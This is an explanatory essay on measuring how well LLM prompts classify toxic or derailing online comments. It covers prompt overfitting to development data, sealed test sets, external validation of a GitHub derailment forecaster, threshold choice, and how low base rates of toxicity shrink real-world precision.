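The guarantee requires the prompts to be fixed before anyone sees the data. For example, a prompt that lists all 1,440 comments with their labels would score 100% on them. With *k* equal to 1, the formula would put its true accuracy within 3.6 points of that, yet the prompt may be useless on any other comment. Setting *k* to 1 is wrong here because the author would have written a different list for a different sample, and *k* has to count every prompt the author might have written.

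This also explains why seeing scores does less damage than seeing errors. Suppose an author writes 20 versions and learns after each one only whether it beat the best so far. Each new version can depend only on the yes-or-no answers up to that point, so the author could have written at most about a million different prompts (2²⁰). On 1,440 comments, this increases the margin from 4.8 to 7.8 points, which is still informative. An author who reads the misclassified comments could respond to their wording in practically unlimited ways, so *k* has no useful upper bound.

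Research on generalisation bounds for prompts deals with this by giving up the count. It asks how probable the chosen prompt was before anyone looked at the data, according to a language model. For a single chosen prompt, one standard form of the bound is

**true error ≤ observed error + sqrt((−ln *P* + ln(*n*/*d*)) / (2*n*))**

where *P* is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt's text. A short, natural prompt has a high *P* and so a tight limit, while a long list of odd exceptions has a tiny *P* and a loose one. Because the bound covers all prompts at once, the author may choose a prompt after seeing the data, provided that the model supplying *P* did not see them. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Akinwande and colleagues obtained limits in 2023 that were often within a few percentage points of the true error, but only with plenty of data.

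The 2025 paper tightens the bound for small samples by telling the language model what the prompt is for, which makes a sensible prompt more probable. The researchers tested this on ETHOS, a set of online comments labelled for hate speech, using 150 to 300 examples. A handwritten prompt had a test error of 0.145. Searching for the highest accuracy produced a 30-word question about hatred towards groups. Its error on the tuning examples was 0.087, about half the handwritten prompt's error on the same examples, but its test error of 0.141 was barely better than the handwritten prompt's. Searching for the lowest bound instead produced "Is this hate speech?", with errors of 0.131 on the tuning examples and 0.112 on the test data. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so this doesn't prove that the shorter prompt is better.

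The best guarantee was an error of at most 0.468, about four times the actual test error, so the bounds cannot replace held-out data. They are even less useful for long prompts. For a 1,500-word prompt whose words the language model gives an average probability of one in ten, the margin on 1,440 comments exceeds 100 percentage points. The bounds also apply only to new comments from the same source. They do, however, support choosing the shorter and more ordinary of two prompts with similar scores.

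### Twenty versions scored on the same 1,440 comments

In their study of sexist and misogynistic comments, Dev and colleagues refined their prompt without held-out data. They scored Prompts 00 to 19 with three models and revised the prompt after reading the models' errors and stated reasons. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficients for selected versions.

| Prompt | Main change | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 | Mistral 7B |
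|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Brief definitions, no examples | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.270 |
| 05 | Cues for tone and sarcasm | 0.330 | 0.366 | 0.325 |
| 08–10 | Ten more examples, strict output format | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.301 |
| 13 | Longer definitions with edge cases | 0.373 | 0.357 | 0.279 |
| 14–16 | "Victim blaming" renamed "deflection" | 0.402 | 0.335 | 0.254 |
| 17 | Two definitions rewritten more clearly | 0.490 | 0.363 | 0.312 |
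| 18 | Fewer examples | 0.485 | 0.398 | 0.383 |
| 19 | 33 examples, rules for overlapping categories | 0.501 | 0.451 | 0.362 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 equally good prompts on 1,440 comments would probably raise the score by a few hundredths at most through luck. GPT-4o's score rose by 0.152, too much for luck alone, so the later prompts fit these comments better than the first one did. The data don't show how much of that rise would remain on new comments.

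More than half of GPT-4o's gain came with Prompt 17, which clarified two definitions, and a change like that could well help elsewhere. For the other two models, the first 16 revisions barely improved scores even on the development data, and both models were below their starting scores at Prompts 14–16. LLaMA's largest gain came with Prompt 19, which added many examples and rules, but Mistral's score fell with the same prompt. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "risked overfitting" and say they limited the risk by choosing few and varied examples, but choosing examples this way doesn't show that overfitting was avoided.

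They also do not say whether the 33 examples come from the 1,440 comments. If all of them do, the model had the answers to about 2% of the test, or 7.5% of the 440 harmful comments.

One category, victim blaming, may account for much of the gain. No model detected it with Prompt 00. The researchers renamed the category twice, finally to "dismissing", and broadened its definition to include minimising or disregarding someone's experience. GPT-4o's F1 for the category rose from 0 to 0.86. The researchers had found 39 of the category's 40 comments by keyword search, so the same people chose the comments, defined the category and rewrote the definition until it matched them.

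How much this contributed depends on how they calculated the Matthews coefficient, which is unclear. They report that the best prompt was 84.1% accurate, wrongly flagging six neutral comments and missing 103 harmful ones. Those figures imply a coefficient of about 0.66 over all twelve categories, not 0.501. Averaging a separate coefficient for each category could produce the lower figure. In that case, the improvement on victim blaming alone, which is based on 40 comments, would add about 0.07, nearly half of the total gain.

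Refining a prompt on a set of comments raises the scores on that set, so the remaining failures are more trustworthy than the successes. Even after the researchers rewrote the definition of discrediting comments, GPT-4o with Prompt 19 classified only 7 of 40 correctly and labeled 21 as neutral. There is little reason to expect better results on new comments of the same kind. The miss rate of 103 in 440 probably also underestimates the rate for similar comments from GitHub.

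Some conclusions don't need held-out data. The study shows that category names matter, since all three models began to detect victim blaming only after the renaming and the new examples. It also shows that the best prompt depends on the model, because Mistral did best with Prompt 18. It does not establish whether Prompt 19 beats Prompt 00 on new comments, or by how much, or whether 33 examples are better than 18.

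The researchers could have run a partial test without labelling any more comments. The source dataset has 9,585 comments labelled as free of such discrimination, and they used 1,000 of them. Running Prompts 00 and 19 on the other 8,585 would have given a false-positive rate on comments that hadn't influenced either prompt. They also used only a sample of the comments in each category that had more than 40, and they could have tested recall on any that were left over.

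### What separate test sets have shown

Studies of automatic prompt optimisation, in which one language model rewrites the prompt for another, usually keep a test set. Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced OPRO in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). OPRO shows a model earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one. Training accuracy was often 5 to 20 percentage points above test accuracy, but they still chose prompts by training score, without a separate validation set. In their trials, training and validation scores rose and fell together, and if every prompt overfits by a similar amount, the ranking of the prompts does not change.

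Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*, made the same choice for a related method and saw no overfitting. They warn that a prompt revised in response to a single error tends to become too specific, so they had the model summarise what several errors had in common. Their argument and OPRO's justify choosing a prompt by its development score, but not publishing that score as an estimate of accuracy. Both teams reported results on separate test questions.

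Refining a prompt sometimes causes little or no overfitting. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, developed Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 to answer medical exam questions. They set aside a random 20% of each of nine datasets as "eyes-off" data and did not look at it until the final test. Average accuracy was 90.6% on the data they had worked with and 91.3% on the eyes-off data. A likely reason is that they compared general techniques, such as retrieving similar solved questions and shuffling the answer options, and did not write rules about particular diseases. A toxicity prompt with a special rule for "Karen" can overfit more easily.

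Prompts that tie on a small development set can perform differently on held-out data, and one may be worse than the prompt it replaces. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the starting prompt got 15 of 24 development items right, and two other prompts each got 16. On the 120 held-out items, the tied prompts scored 59.17% and 50.83%, compared with 53.33% for the starting prompt.

Even the better prompt's gain is uncertain. It fixed seven held-out items and broke none. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, a split this uneven would have a probability of 0.016. But the researchers had tested seven alternatives, and a Bonferroni correction for all seven raises the probability to 0.11. Repeated runs of the starting prompt also varied by about 3.3 points. A second set of 120 items showed a similar gain of 5 points, which is better evidence than any further analysis of the first set.

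Mitra and Mahmud measured the effect of leaking test data into prompt optimisation. Their task was to decide whether a statement is hearsay under US law. Like toxicity detection, this requires a model to apply a written definition to a short text. The starting prompt got 44 of 64 test items right (68.8%). When the optimiser received only training items, the revised prompt got 47 right (73.4%). When it also received the test items as feedback, the revised prompt got 61 right (95.3%). The size of the gap is uncertain because this was a single run of an early version of their optimiser, but most of the improvement to 95.3% clearly came from fitting those 64 items.

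The test items were kept hidden in the main experiments. Across 17 revised prompts for various tasks, the average gain was 7.9 points on the tuning data and 5.2 on the test data, but the gains varied widely. One hearsay prompt rose from 76% to 96% on 25 tuning items, but only from 35 to 36 correct on 49 test items, because the revision fixed seven test items and broke six. Counting fixed and broken comments separately is useful when comparing two versions of a toxicity prompt, since many decisions can change while the score stays the same.

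Mitra and Mahmud also searched the prompts for eight-word sequences copied from the datasets. They found none in 16 of the 19 prompts and only generic phrases in the other three. This check is easy and worth running on any prompt with worked examples, but it misses paraphrases.

### Prompts that work at home and fail elsewhere

A prompt can overfit to the kind of data it was optimised on, and testing it on held-out comments from the same source won't reveal this. Fu and colleagues call the problem prompt distributional overfitting. It occurs when optimisation lowers a prompt's training error but widens the gap between that error and its error on a different kind of data.

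In their experiments, the researchers used an optimiser to tune prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested the prompts on puzzles with five or seven. Compared with the starting prompt, prompts from an existing optimiser, TextGrad, raised accuracy on held-out three-object puzzles from 91.0% to 92.2% on one task and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other, so they would have passed a conventional held-out test. But on the seven-object puzzles, average accuracy for two of the test models fell from 42.0% to 39.8%, while the prompt grew from 41 tokens (words or word fragments) to 351.

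Fu and colleagues blame prompts that are both long and full of narrow rules. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

**inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)**

where a rule's scope is the degree to which it is relevant to inputs in general, from 0 to 1. Length can be counted, but nobody can measure scope exactly, so their remedy, TextReg, has a language model judge it in three stages. First, the model examines each proposed correction and discards those that concern only particular examples or style. It also keeps a record of rules that keep coming up, because a correction prompted by many different errors is more likely to be general. After each rewrite, a second check looks for growth of more than 20% in length and for rules that have become narrower. If it finds either, the next rewrite includes an instruction to shorten or generalise, although a correction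 that the task needs takes priority.

The table shows accuracy averaged over four test models.

| Test puzzles | TextGrad | TextGrad with a length penalty | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 49.8% | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 46.1% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Tracking objects, 5 objects | 59.4% | 60.2% | 68.4% |
| Tracking objects, 7 objects | 57.7% | 58.6% | 64.1% |

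TextReg scored between 5 and 9 points higher than TextGrad on these puzzles and about 2 points lower on the three-object ones. Penalising length alone achieved only part of this gain, so narrow rules seem to matter as well as prompt length. These results come from small models solving puzzles with definite answers, and nobody has shown the same gains for toxicity. Some of the difference may come from moving prompts to models other than the one they were tuned on, though TextReg kept its lead in two checks that used the same model for tuning and testing.

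Someone who refines a toxicity prompt by hand can apply the same idea without the software. Each new rule should be based on errors from several repositories, and the person writing it should be able to say which future comments it would help classify. "Treat a joke about a group's intelligence as demeaning" is general enough, but a rule about one project's mascot is too narrow. Removing each rule in turn and rescoring the development data shows which rules improve the score.

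A test is stricter when its comments also cover different subjects from those used to develop the prompt. The 500 test tasks in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* cover 254 topics, none of which were used in the optimisation. Optimising the prompt still raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks used for the search. Splitting GitHub comments by repository and date, as described earlier, serves a similar purpose.

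### A procedure for separating the data

1. Before writing the first prompt, split the labelled comments into a reading set, a selection set and a sealed test set. The author may read the reading set freely and take examples from it. The selection set supplies only scores, for choosing versions, thresholds and models. Whole repositories go into one set.
2. Size the sealed set by its toxic comments. With 100 independent ones, a recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 8 points. If possible, someone who is not writing the prompt should keep the labels.
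3. Log every look at the data, including looks that led to no change. An entry needs the version, the data, what the author saw and what the author did next.
4. Freeze the classifier. This covers the full prompt with its examples, the exact model version and settings, the threshold, and the code that prepares comments and reads the model's answers. Write down the main measure and any comparisons at the same time, and store a dated copy where nobody can quietly edit it.
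5. Score the sealed set once. Run the first prompt, or a one-sentence prompt, on the same comments to find out what the refinement gained. If the plan includes repeated runs, report them all.
6. Publish the result whatever it is, together with the log or at least the number of versions, models and thresholds tried.

An invented log shows how a test set loses its independence.

| Version | Data | What the author saw | What followed |
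|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Reading set | Comments and errors | New rules and examples |
| 4–6 | Selection set | Scores only | Chose version 5 and a threshold of 45 |
| 5 | Sealed set | Final score and errors | Published the score |
| 7 | Sealed set | Improved score | Cannot publish this as a held-out score |

Version 5's score remains valid because the author read the errors only after the classifier was final. If the author wrote version 7 after reading those errors, its score on the same test set is not valid. Deleting the comments that inspired the new rules would not fix this, since the rules may also fit similar comments that remain in the set.

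Smaller breaches call for judgement. If the software crashes or fails to read some answers, the author can fix it and rerun the test, provided the fix doesn't depend on the labels. An author who saw only an overall score before revising the prompt has done limited damage, but should still log the look and confirm the next score on a fresh test set. A public dataset that another team used to tune its prompt is development data for anyone who borrows that prompt.

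The errors on a used test set are often the best material for improving the next version of the prompt. The new test set should preferably contain comments from repositories and months that the prompt writer has not yet seen. Labelling several batches at the start, keeping them sealed, and opening one for each major version lets the prompt writer learn from the errors and still measure how well each version works.

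## Testing on an independent dataset from the same platform

A sealed test set measures how well a prompt classifies new comments from the collection used to develop it. Those comments came from the same search and the same annotators labelled them, so the prompt may fit the peculiarities of both as well as toxicity itself. A dataset that other people collected and labelled on the same platform changes the search and the annotators but keeps the conversations broadly similar. A drop in F1 is harder to interpret, however, because it may reflect overfitting, a smaller share of toxic text, the need for a different threshold or another definition of toxicity.

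The derailment study *Toxicity Ahead* is a good case for separating these causes because Imran and colleagues published precision and recall for two prompts, two models and four thresholds, both on their own GitHub threads and on the older threads from Raman and colleagues.

### Forecasting toxicity before it appears

The classifier in this study forecasts toxicity instead of detecting it. It is given the start of a GitHub thread and estimates the probability that the conversation will turn toxic. The researchers removed the first toxic comment and everything after it from each toxic thread. That comment was typically the eighth in the thread. The first sign of trouble, which they call a derailment point, was typically the fourth. At one derailment point, a user complains that it is rude to assume everyone who opens an issue is lazy.

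The forecast takes two prompts. The first asks the model to summarise how people are talking to each other, in seven steps:

1. Identify the main elements of the conversation.
2. Leave out code, quotations and technical arguments.
3. Infer what each participant wants.
4. Name the rhetorical tactics each one uses.
5. Track how the tone changes.
6. Find what triggers tension.
7. Combine all this into a short summary.

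The second prompt gives the model only the summary, and the model estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the conversation will become toxic. A moderator can read the summary to see why the classifier flagged a thread. But if the summary misses something, the model cannot recover it in the second step. In one failed forecast, the summary described a sarcastic exchange about image quality as "critical but not confrontational". Imran and colleagues ran both prompts on two open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3.

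This task is easier than a live tool's, because the researchers knew where the toxicity began and cut the thread just before it. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, call a forecast from such a predetermined point "static" and object that it assumes unrealistic knowledge of when a conversation is about to end. A live tool has to decide after every comment, and a single alarm anywhere in a calm thread counts as a false positive. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, tested 13 models this way on Reddit debates, about half of which ended in a personal attack. The most accurate model was right 71.0% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 34.2%. The data and models differ too much for a direct comparison with GitHub, but a static score is a poor guide to how often a live tool would raise false alarms.

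Imran and colleagues also do not describe a similar cut for the non-toxic threads. If the model was given those threads in full, its input often included the solution to the problem, a clue that a live tool would not have. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) reused earlier GitHub data from Imran and colleagues and shortened the civil conversations in their training sets so that a model could not infer the label from length.

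### The first 366 threads are development data

The researchers first tested the prompt on 159 derailed threads and 207 non-toxic ones. It had an F1 of 0.901 with Qwen and a threshold of 0.3.

The prompt drew on an analysis of the same 159 threads, so this is not a held-out score. Imran and colleagues had found more uses of "you", more negation and more questions in 382 comments at derailment points than in ordinary comments. They had also labelled the tone of these comments and the trigger of each derailment, most often a failed tool (23%) or a technical disagreement (20%). The prompt's steps on tactics, tone and tension reflect these findings. The researchers tried a longer prompt that defined each tone and trigger, but dropped the definitions because the summaries became wordy and inconsistent. They then scored the final prompt on all 366 threads at four thresholds and highlighted the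 best result.

In their earlier study, Imran and colleagues had tested a seven-step predecessor of the prompt, with those definitions, on an overlapping set of threads and published an analysis of its errors. Its most common failure was to underestimate frustration and other subtle signs of trouble.

The prompt may not overfit, since its steps are general and it has no rule as narrow as the one about "Karen", but results on the 366 threads cannot show whether it does. The researchers' test of which steps matter has the same limitation. Removing the step on tone lowered F1 from 0.901 to 0.831, and removing the one on tension lowered it to 0.842. Both drops were statistically significant, but they show only that these steps help on the threads that inspired them. Repeating the test on Raman and colleagues' threads would have shown which steps also help on independent data.

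The choice of threads also makes recall look higher than it would be in practice. Annotators began with 198 toxic threads and excluded 34 in which toxicity appeared without warning, as well as five on which they could not agree. Qwen flagged 137 of the remaining 159, for a recall of 0.862. If the 34 threads were included and Qwen missed them all, its recall would be 0.71.

### Why F1 fell from 0.901 to 0.797

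For external validation, the researchers used Raman and colleagues' threads from 2012 to 2018, none of which overlap with the first dataset. Only 314 threads had labels for individual comments, which the researchers needed to locate the first toxic one. They excluded six that opened with a toxic comment, leaving 308. The next table compares Qwen's results at the same threshold of 0.3, with counts reconstructed from the published precision and recall.

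| | Own threads | Raman and colleagues' threads |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic share | 159 of 366 (43%) | 65 of 308 (21%) |
| Recall | 137 of 159 (0.862) | 55 of 65 (0.846) |
| False-positive rate | 8 of 207 (3.9%) | 18 of 243 (7.4%) |
| Precision | 0.945 | 0.753 |
| F1 | 0.901 | 0.797 |

Recall hardly changed, while the false-positive rate nearly doubled and the share of toxic threads halved. A formula for F1 separates these effects. With *b* as the base rate, *r* as recall and *f* as the false-positive rate,

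**F1 = 2*br* / (*b* + *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)**

If recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same and only the base rate had changed, from 0.434 to 0.211, F1 would have fallen by 0.042, to 0.859. The changed error rates account for the other 0.062 of the drop, nearly all of it because of the extra false positives.

This split depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the error rates first lowers F1 only to 0.871, and the new class balance then lowers it by another 0.074, because a high false-positive rate reduces F1 more when more of the threads are harmless. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.058 of the drop to the class balance and 0.046 to the error rates. About half of the drop therefore does not reflect the quality of the prompt.

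The other half is uncertain because the samples are small. A recall of 55 out of 65 has a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.91, which includes the old value. If the true false-positive rate were the same in both datasets, a gap as large as the one between 8 of 207 and 18 of 243 would appear about one time in ten. The external F1 has a margin of error of about 0.07.

The rise in false alarms, if real, may be due to how the harmless threads were chosen. Imran and colleagues took theirs from just before and after toxic threads, whereas Raman and colleagues found some of theirs by searching for heated discussions, so those threads presumably contain more tension. The classifier already tended to mistake firm disagreement for hostility in the first dataset, for example when people argued civilly about changes to a game.

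The external test was also harder because the researchers did not remove threads with sudden toxicity, yet recall held up. Either few of the 65 toxic threads were of that kind, or the classifier responds to heated discussion that the annotators would not have called a derailment. Forecasting remains harder than detection on these threads. Qwen classified 280 of the 308 correctly (91%), while Rahman and colleagues' detection pipeline classified 297 of 314 correctly (95%).

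The formula also helps compare the team's two papers. The earlier prompt's best F1 was 0.70 with Llama 3.1, and the later one's was 0.852 with Llama 3.3. But the earlier test had 696 non-toxic threads and 127 derailed ones. At that class balance, the later prompt's error rates would give an F1 of only 0.73, so most of the apparent progress comes from testing on a smaller share of non-toxic threads.

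### The lead over an older prompt

Even after correcting for class balance, F1 may drop only because the new threads are harder. Comparing the tuned prompt with one not tuned to the first dataset helps, because both are tested on the same new threads. The tuned prompt's lead should shrink on the new data if it comes from peculiarities of the first dataset, but persist if it comes from general patterns in how arguments start. The change in the lead is therefore better evidence of overfitting than the change in the raw score.

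The baseline in this study is a general-purpose prompt for summarizing conversations, taken from *How Did We Get Here?* (Hua, Chernogor and colleagues, 2024). The prompt shows the model several human-written summaries instead of a list of steps. The table gives F1 at a threshold of 0.3, with the number of misclassified threads in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Older prompt | Tuned prompt | Lead in F1 |
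|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, own threads | 0.747 (65 errors) | 0.901 (30 errors) | 0.154 |
| Qwen, Raman and colleagues' threads | 0.754 (30 errors) | 0.797 (28 errors) | 0.043 |
| Llama, own threads | 0.807 (55 errors) | 0.852 (45 errors) | 0.045 |
| Llama, Raman and colleagues' threads | 0.734 (34 errors) | 0.735 (39 errors) | 0.001 |

On the threads that inspired it, the tuned prompt made fewer than half as many errors with Qwen as the older prompt did. On the 308 external threads, it classified only two more correctly than the older prompt, because it found nine more toxic threads but raised seven more false alarms. The older prompt's F1 rose slightly on the external threads, so they were not harder for every prompt. Class balance explains little of the drop in the tuned prompt's advantage. If both prompts had kept their error rates from the original threads, its F1 lead with Qwen would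 have shrunk only to about 0.12.

Llama's results are less clear. At a threshold of 0.3, the tuned prompt's lead over the older one nearly disappears, and it makes five more errors. But if each prompt is scored at its own best threshold, the lead grows from 0.002 on the first dataset to 0.042 on the second. That comparison is flawed because it chooses the second dataset's thresholds after the results are known. A fairer comparison fixes each prompt's threshold at its best value on the first dataset (0.1 for the older prompt, 0.3 for the tuned one). The scores on the second dataset are then 0.708 and 0.735, a lead of 0.027, which shows no sign of overfitting.

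Qwen's lead may also have shrunk because a poorly chosen threshold for the older prompt had inflated it in the first dataset. At a threshold of 0.3, the older prompt caught only 60% of the toxic threads in that dataset and raised two false alarms, which suggests that the threshold was too high for it. At 0.1, it flagged almost every thread. The researchers tested nothing in between, and a threshold of 0.2 might have narrowed the original gap of 0.154 considerably.

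It is also unclear how independent the baseline was. Imran and colleagues attribute the prompt to Hua and colleagues but also describe adapting it with GitHub examples, and they do not make clear which version produced the scores. In their earlier study, which tested the two versions separately, the best F1 was 0.59 for the original, 0.63 for the GitHub version and 0.70 for the seven-step prompt.

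The tuned prompt is a reasonable choice, but its advantage over the older prompt is likely to be a few hundredths, and possibly zero, rather than 0.154. A test comparing the number of threads that only the tuned prompt got right with the number that only the older prompt got right would make this estimate firmer. The researchers ran such a test for the removed steps but do not report one for the external data. They published their output logs, so someone else could run it.

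The researchers also tested CRAFT, a neural network from 2019, whose best F1 on their own threads was 0.580. Flagging every thread would have scored 0.606, so beating CRAFT is very little evidence that a classifier works well.

### A threshold that did not transfer

Llama's reported external F1 is 0.776, at a threshold of 0.5. The best threshold on the first dataset was 0.3, which gives an external F1 of 0.735. A moderator, who has to fix the threshold in advance, would have got the lower score. The higher score is a development score because the threshold was chosen on the external data, even though the prompt was developed without that data. Qwen's best threshold was 0.3 on both datasets, so fixing it in advance would have given the same external F1 of 0.797.

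The next table shows the tuned prompt's results with Llama. The first figure in each cell is for the researchers' own threads, and the second is for Raman and colleagues' threads.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.962 / 0.908 | 31.4% / 23.0% | 0.812 / 0.656 |
| 0.3 | 0.818 / 0.831 | 7.7% / 11.5% | 0.852 / 0.735 |
| 0.5 | 0.686 / 0.800 | 3.9% / 7.0% | 0.790 / 0.776 |
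| 0.7 | 0.491 / 0.692 | 1.0% / 4.5% | 0.653 / 0.744 |

On the external data, Llama gave high scores to a larger share of both toxic and harmless threads, so a score of 0.5 meant something different in the two datasets. The smaller share of toxic threads in the external data cannot explain the change in the best threshold, because with the original error rates and the external class balance, F1 would still have been higher at 0.3 (0.78) than at 0.5 (0.75).

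Other researchers in this field choose the threshold on separate data. Tran and colleagues picked the threshold with the highest accuracy on their development set, then applied it to the test set. They say the choice of threshold is critical to the task and that earlier work had not addressed it. Kim and colleagues describe fixing the threshold on validation data as normal practice.

A moderator may still reasonably want to adjust the threshold for a new site, which requires some labelled threads from the site to choose the threshold and others to test it. The result then supports a narrower claim, that the prompt works on a new site after someone has labelled a certain number of threads there. The external set had only 65 toxic threads, so splitting it in two would have left about 32 for the test, too few to estimate recall precisely.

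It also helps to report a measure that needs no threshold. Yuan and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and depends only on how well the classifier ranks toxic threads above harmless ones. In their most extreme case, models trained on the GitHub threads and tested on Reddit debates had a best macro F1 of about 36 out of 100, compared with 50 for random guessing. The best area under the curve was about 58, also against 50 for guessing. The models could still rank conversations slightly better than chance, but classifying them with the GitHub threshold gave worse results than guessing.

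The area under the precision-recall curve for random guessing equals the base rate, which is 50% in the Reddit test set but about 23% in the GitHub one. A drop in the area between two datasets can therefore also come from a change in class balance.

### A trained classifier whose scores moved in opposite directions

Scores on external data do not always fall. In Li's Chalmers master's thesis, trained classifiers scored higher at spotting ethical concerns in an unseen project, Ansible, but lower at sorting them into themes.

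Macro F1 rose by 0.07 because the classifier flagged fewer harmless comments as concerns, with the false-positive rate falling from 25% to 8%. Recall fell from 63% to 55%, although with only 60 concerns in the test set, this drop could be chance. Li attributes the higher score to the harmless comments and to the mix of classes in the test set. The mix can't be the reason, because concerns made up 38% of the Ansible comments and 34% of the development data, and at the old error rates this difference would have raised macro F1 by only about 0.01. The harmless Ansible comments were probably easier to recognise than those in the development data.

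The fall of 0.26 in the theme score is harder to dismiss, even though it is based on few comments. The classifier assigned five of the six comments about honesty to the theme of fairness. One of the six themes did not occur in Ansible, but excluding it from the development score as well changes that score by less than 0.01. When comments were divided into 18 finer categories, the F1 for personal attacks, the category closest to what other studies call toxicity, fell from 0.64 to 0.14 on 11 comments. A moderator who adopted the classifier because its overall score improved would have had poor results on insults.

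The test was also less independent than the one on Raman and colleagues' threads. Li labelled both the development data and the Ansible comments, and found them with the same kind of keyword search. Li acknowledges in the thesis that this search may favour methods that rely on characteristic words, as these classifiers do. Ansible comments retrieved with those keywords would contain many of the same words as the development data. The test therefore shows how the classifiers perform on a new project, but not how they perform with another team's labels or another way of finding comments.

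### How to read an external score

1. List what differs from the development data: the projects, period, search method, annotators and definition. The score is evidence only about the things that changed.
2. Check whether the researchers fixed the prompt, model and threshold before the test. If they report the best of several thresholds, look for the score at the one that was best on the development data.
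3. Reconstruct the counts. Recall times the number of toxic texts gives the correct flags, and dividing these by precision gives all flags. The difference between the two is the number of false alarms.
4. Put the old recall and false-positive rate into the F1 formula with the new base rate. The gap between the old score and this result is the effect of class balance. Repeat the calculation in the other order to see how firm the split is.
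5. Calculate intervals for recall and the false-positive rate on the new data. With fewer than a hundred toxic texts, a change of several points in recall may be chance.
6. Compare the tuned prompt with a simple or older prompt on both datasets, at thresholds fixed in advance, and count the errors as well as comparing F1. Also compare it with flagging everything, which has an F1 of 2*b* / (1 + *b*). That is 0.61 for Imran and colleagues' own threads and 0.35 for the external ones.
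7. Look at the categories that matter to the moderator separately, along with the number of texts behind each score.
8. Read the new errors. If many of them look like correct answers under the prompt's own definition, relabel a sample before blaming the prompt.

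## Estimating performance where toxic text is rare

About one in five of the older threads in the external test was toxic, compared with less than one in a hundred on GitHub as a whole. A prompt with an F1 of 0.797 on those threads could therefore be wrong about most of what it flags in ordinary traffic. Estimating how often it would be wrong requires the error rates from the test, the base rate of toxicity in ordinary traffic, and a judgement about whether the error rates will stay the same.

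### From 21% toxic to 0.76%

Rahman and colleagues labelled 946 of 124,757 GitHub conversations as toxic, which is 0.76%. On the older threads, Imran and colleagues' forecasting prompt had a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 7.4%. If both rates held in the larger collection, the prompt would flag about 800 of the 946 toxic conversations and about 9,170 of the 123,811 non-toxic ones. Only 8% of its flags would be correct, compared with 75% in the test, and its F1 would be about 0.15.

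The false-positive rate is based on 18 errors in 243 harmless threads, so its 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 11.4%. Across that interval, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 12% to 5%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.65%. A sample of 243 harmless threads is too small to demonstrate that, because even if the classifier flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

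Rarity can also change which classifier scores better. Rahman and colleagues tested Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on 898 labelled threads. It detected only 101 of the 202 toxic threads but classified all 696 harmless ones correctly, for an F1 of 0.67, well below the forecasting classifier's 0.797. But because it raised no false alarms in those 696 threads, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.43%. At a base rate of 0.76%, its F1 would then be between 0.48 and 0.67, far above the forecasting classifier's 0.15. The comparison is not a fair one, because the two tests used different threads and detecting toxicity is easier than forecasting it. Still, someone who picks a prompt by its F1 on an enriched test set may pick the wrong one for ordinary traffic.

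The number of flags is a poor guide to how common toxicity is, too. In the projection, the prompt flags 8% of conversations, more than ten times the true share. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a correction that they use at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. With *r* as recall and *f* as the false-positive rate,

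**true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)**

With the exact rates, the formula recovers 0.76%. With *f* at 4.7% it gives 4.1%, and with *f* at 11.4% it gives a negative number. The correction is therefore useless unless the uncertainty in *f* is small compared with the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest's staff therefore tune their prompts to minimize false positives while maintaining a minimum recall.

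Tests on random samples confirm that enriched datasets overstate performance. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Detectors had an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's test sentences. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model given only a prompt, average precision on English text fell from 38.8% to 4.6%. *NaijaHate* (2024), a similar study of Nigerian tweets, found that the usual datasets overestimate real performance at least twofold.

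Part of that drop comes from the low base rate, at which random guessing would score only about 0.7%. The text was also different. Nearly a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, and offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones. Moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most samples. To catch more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of tweets.

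### Ordinary harmless text may be easier

The 8% figure is probably too low for GitHub. Some of the harmless threads in the external test came from searches for heated discussions, whereas a typical GitHub conversation is a short exchange about a bug, which few classifiers would mistake for toxic.

Medical researchers call this kind of change the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that people close to the diagnostic cut-off are the easiest to misclassify. Where a disease is rare, most healthy people are far from the cut-off, so a test typically raises fewer false alarms per healthy person. It also tends to miss a larger share of the sick, because more of them are borderline cases. The projection's recall of 0.85 and its rate of 7.4% may therefore both be too high.

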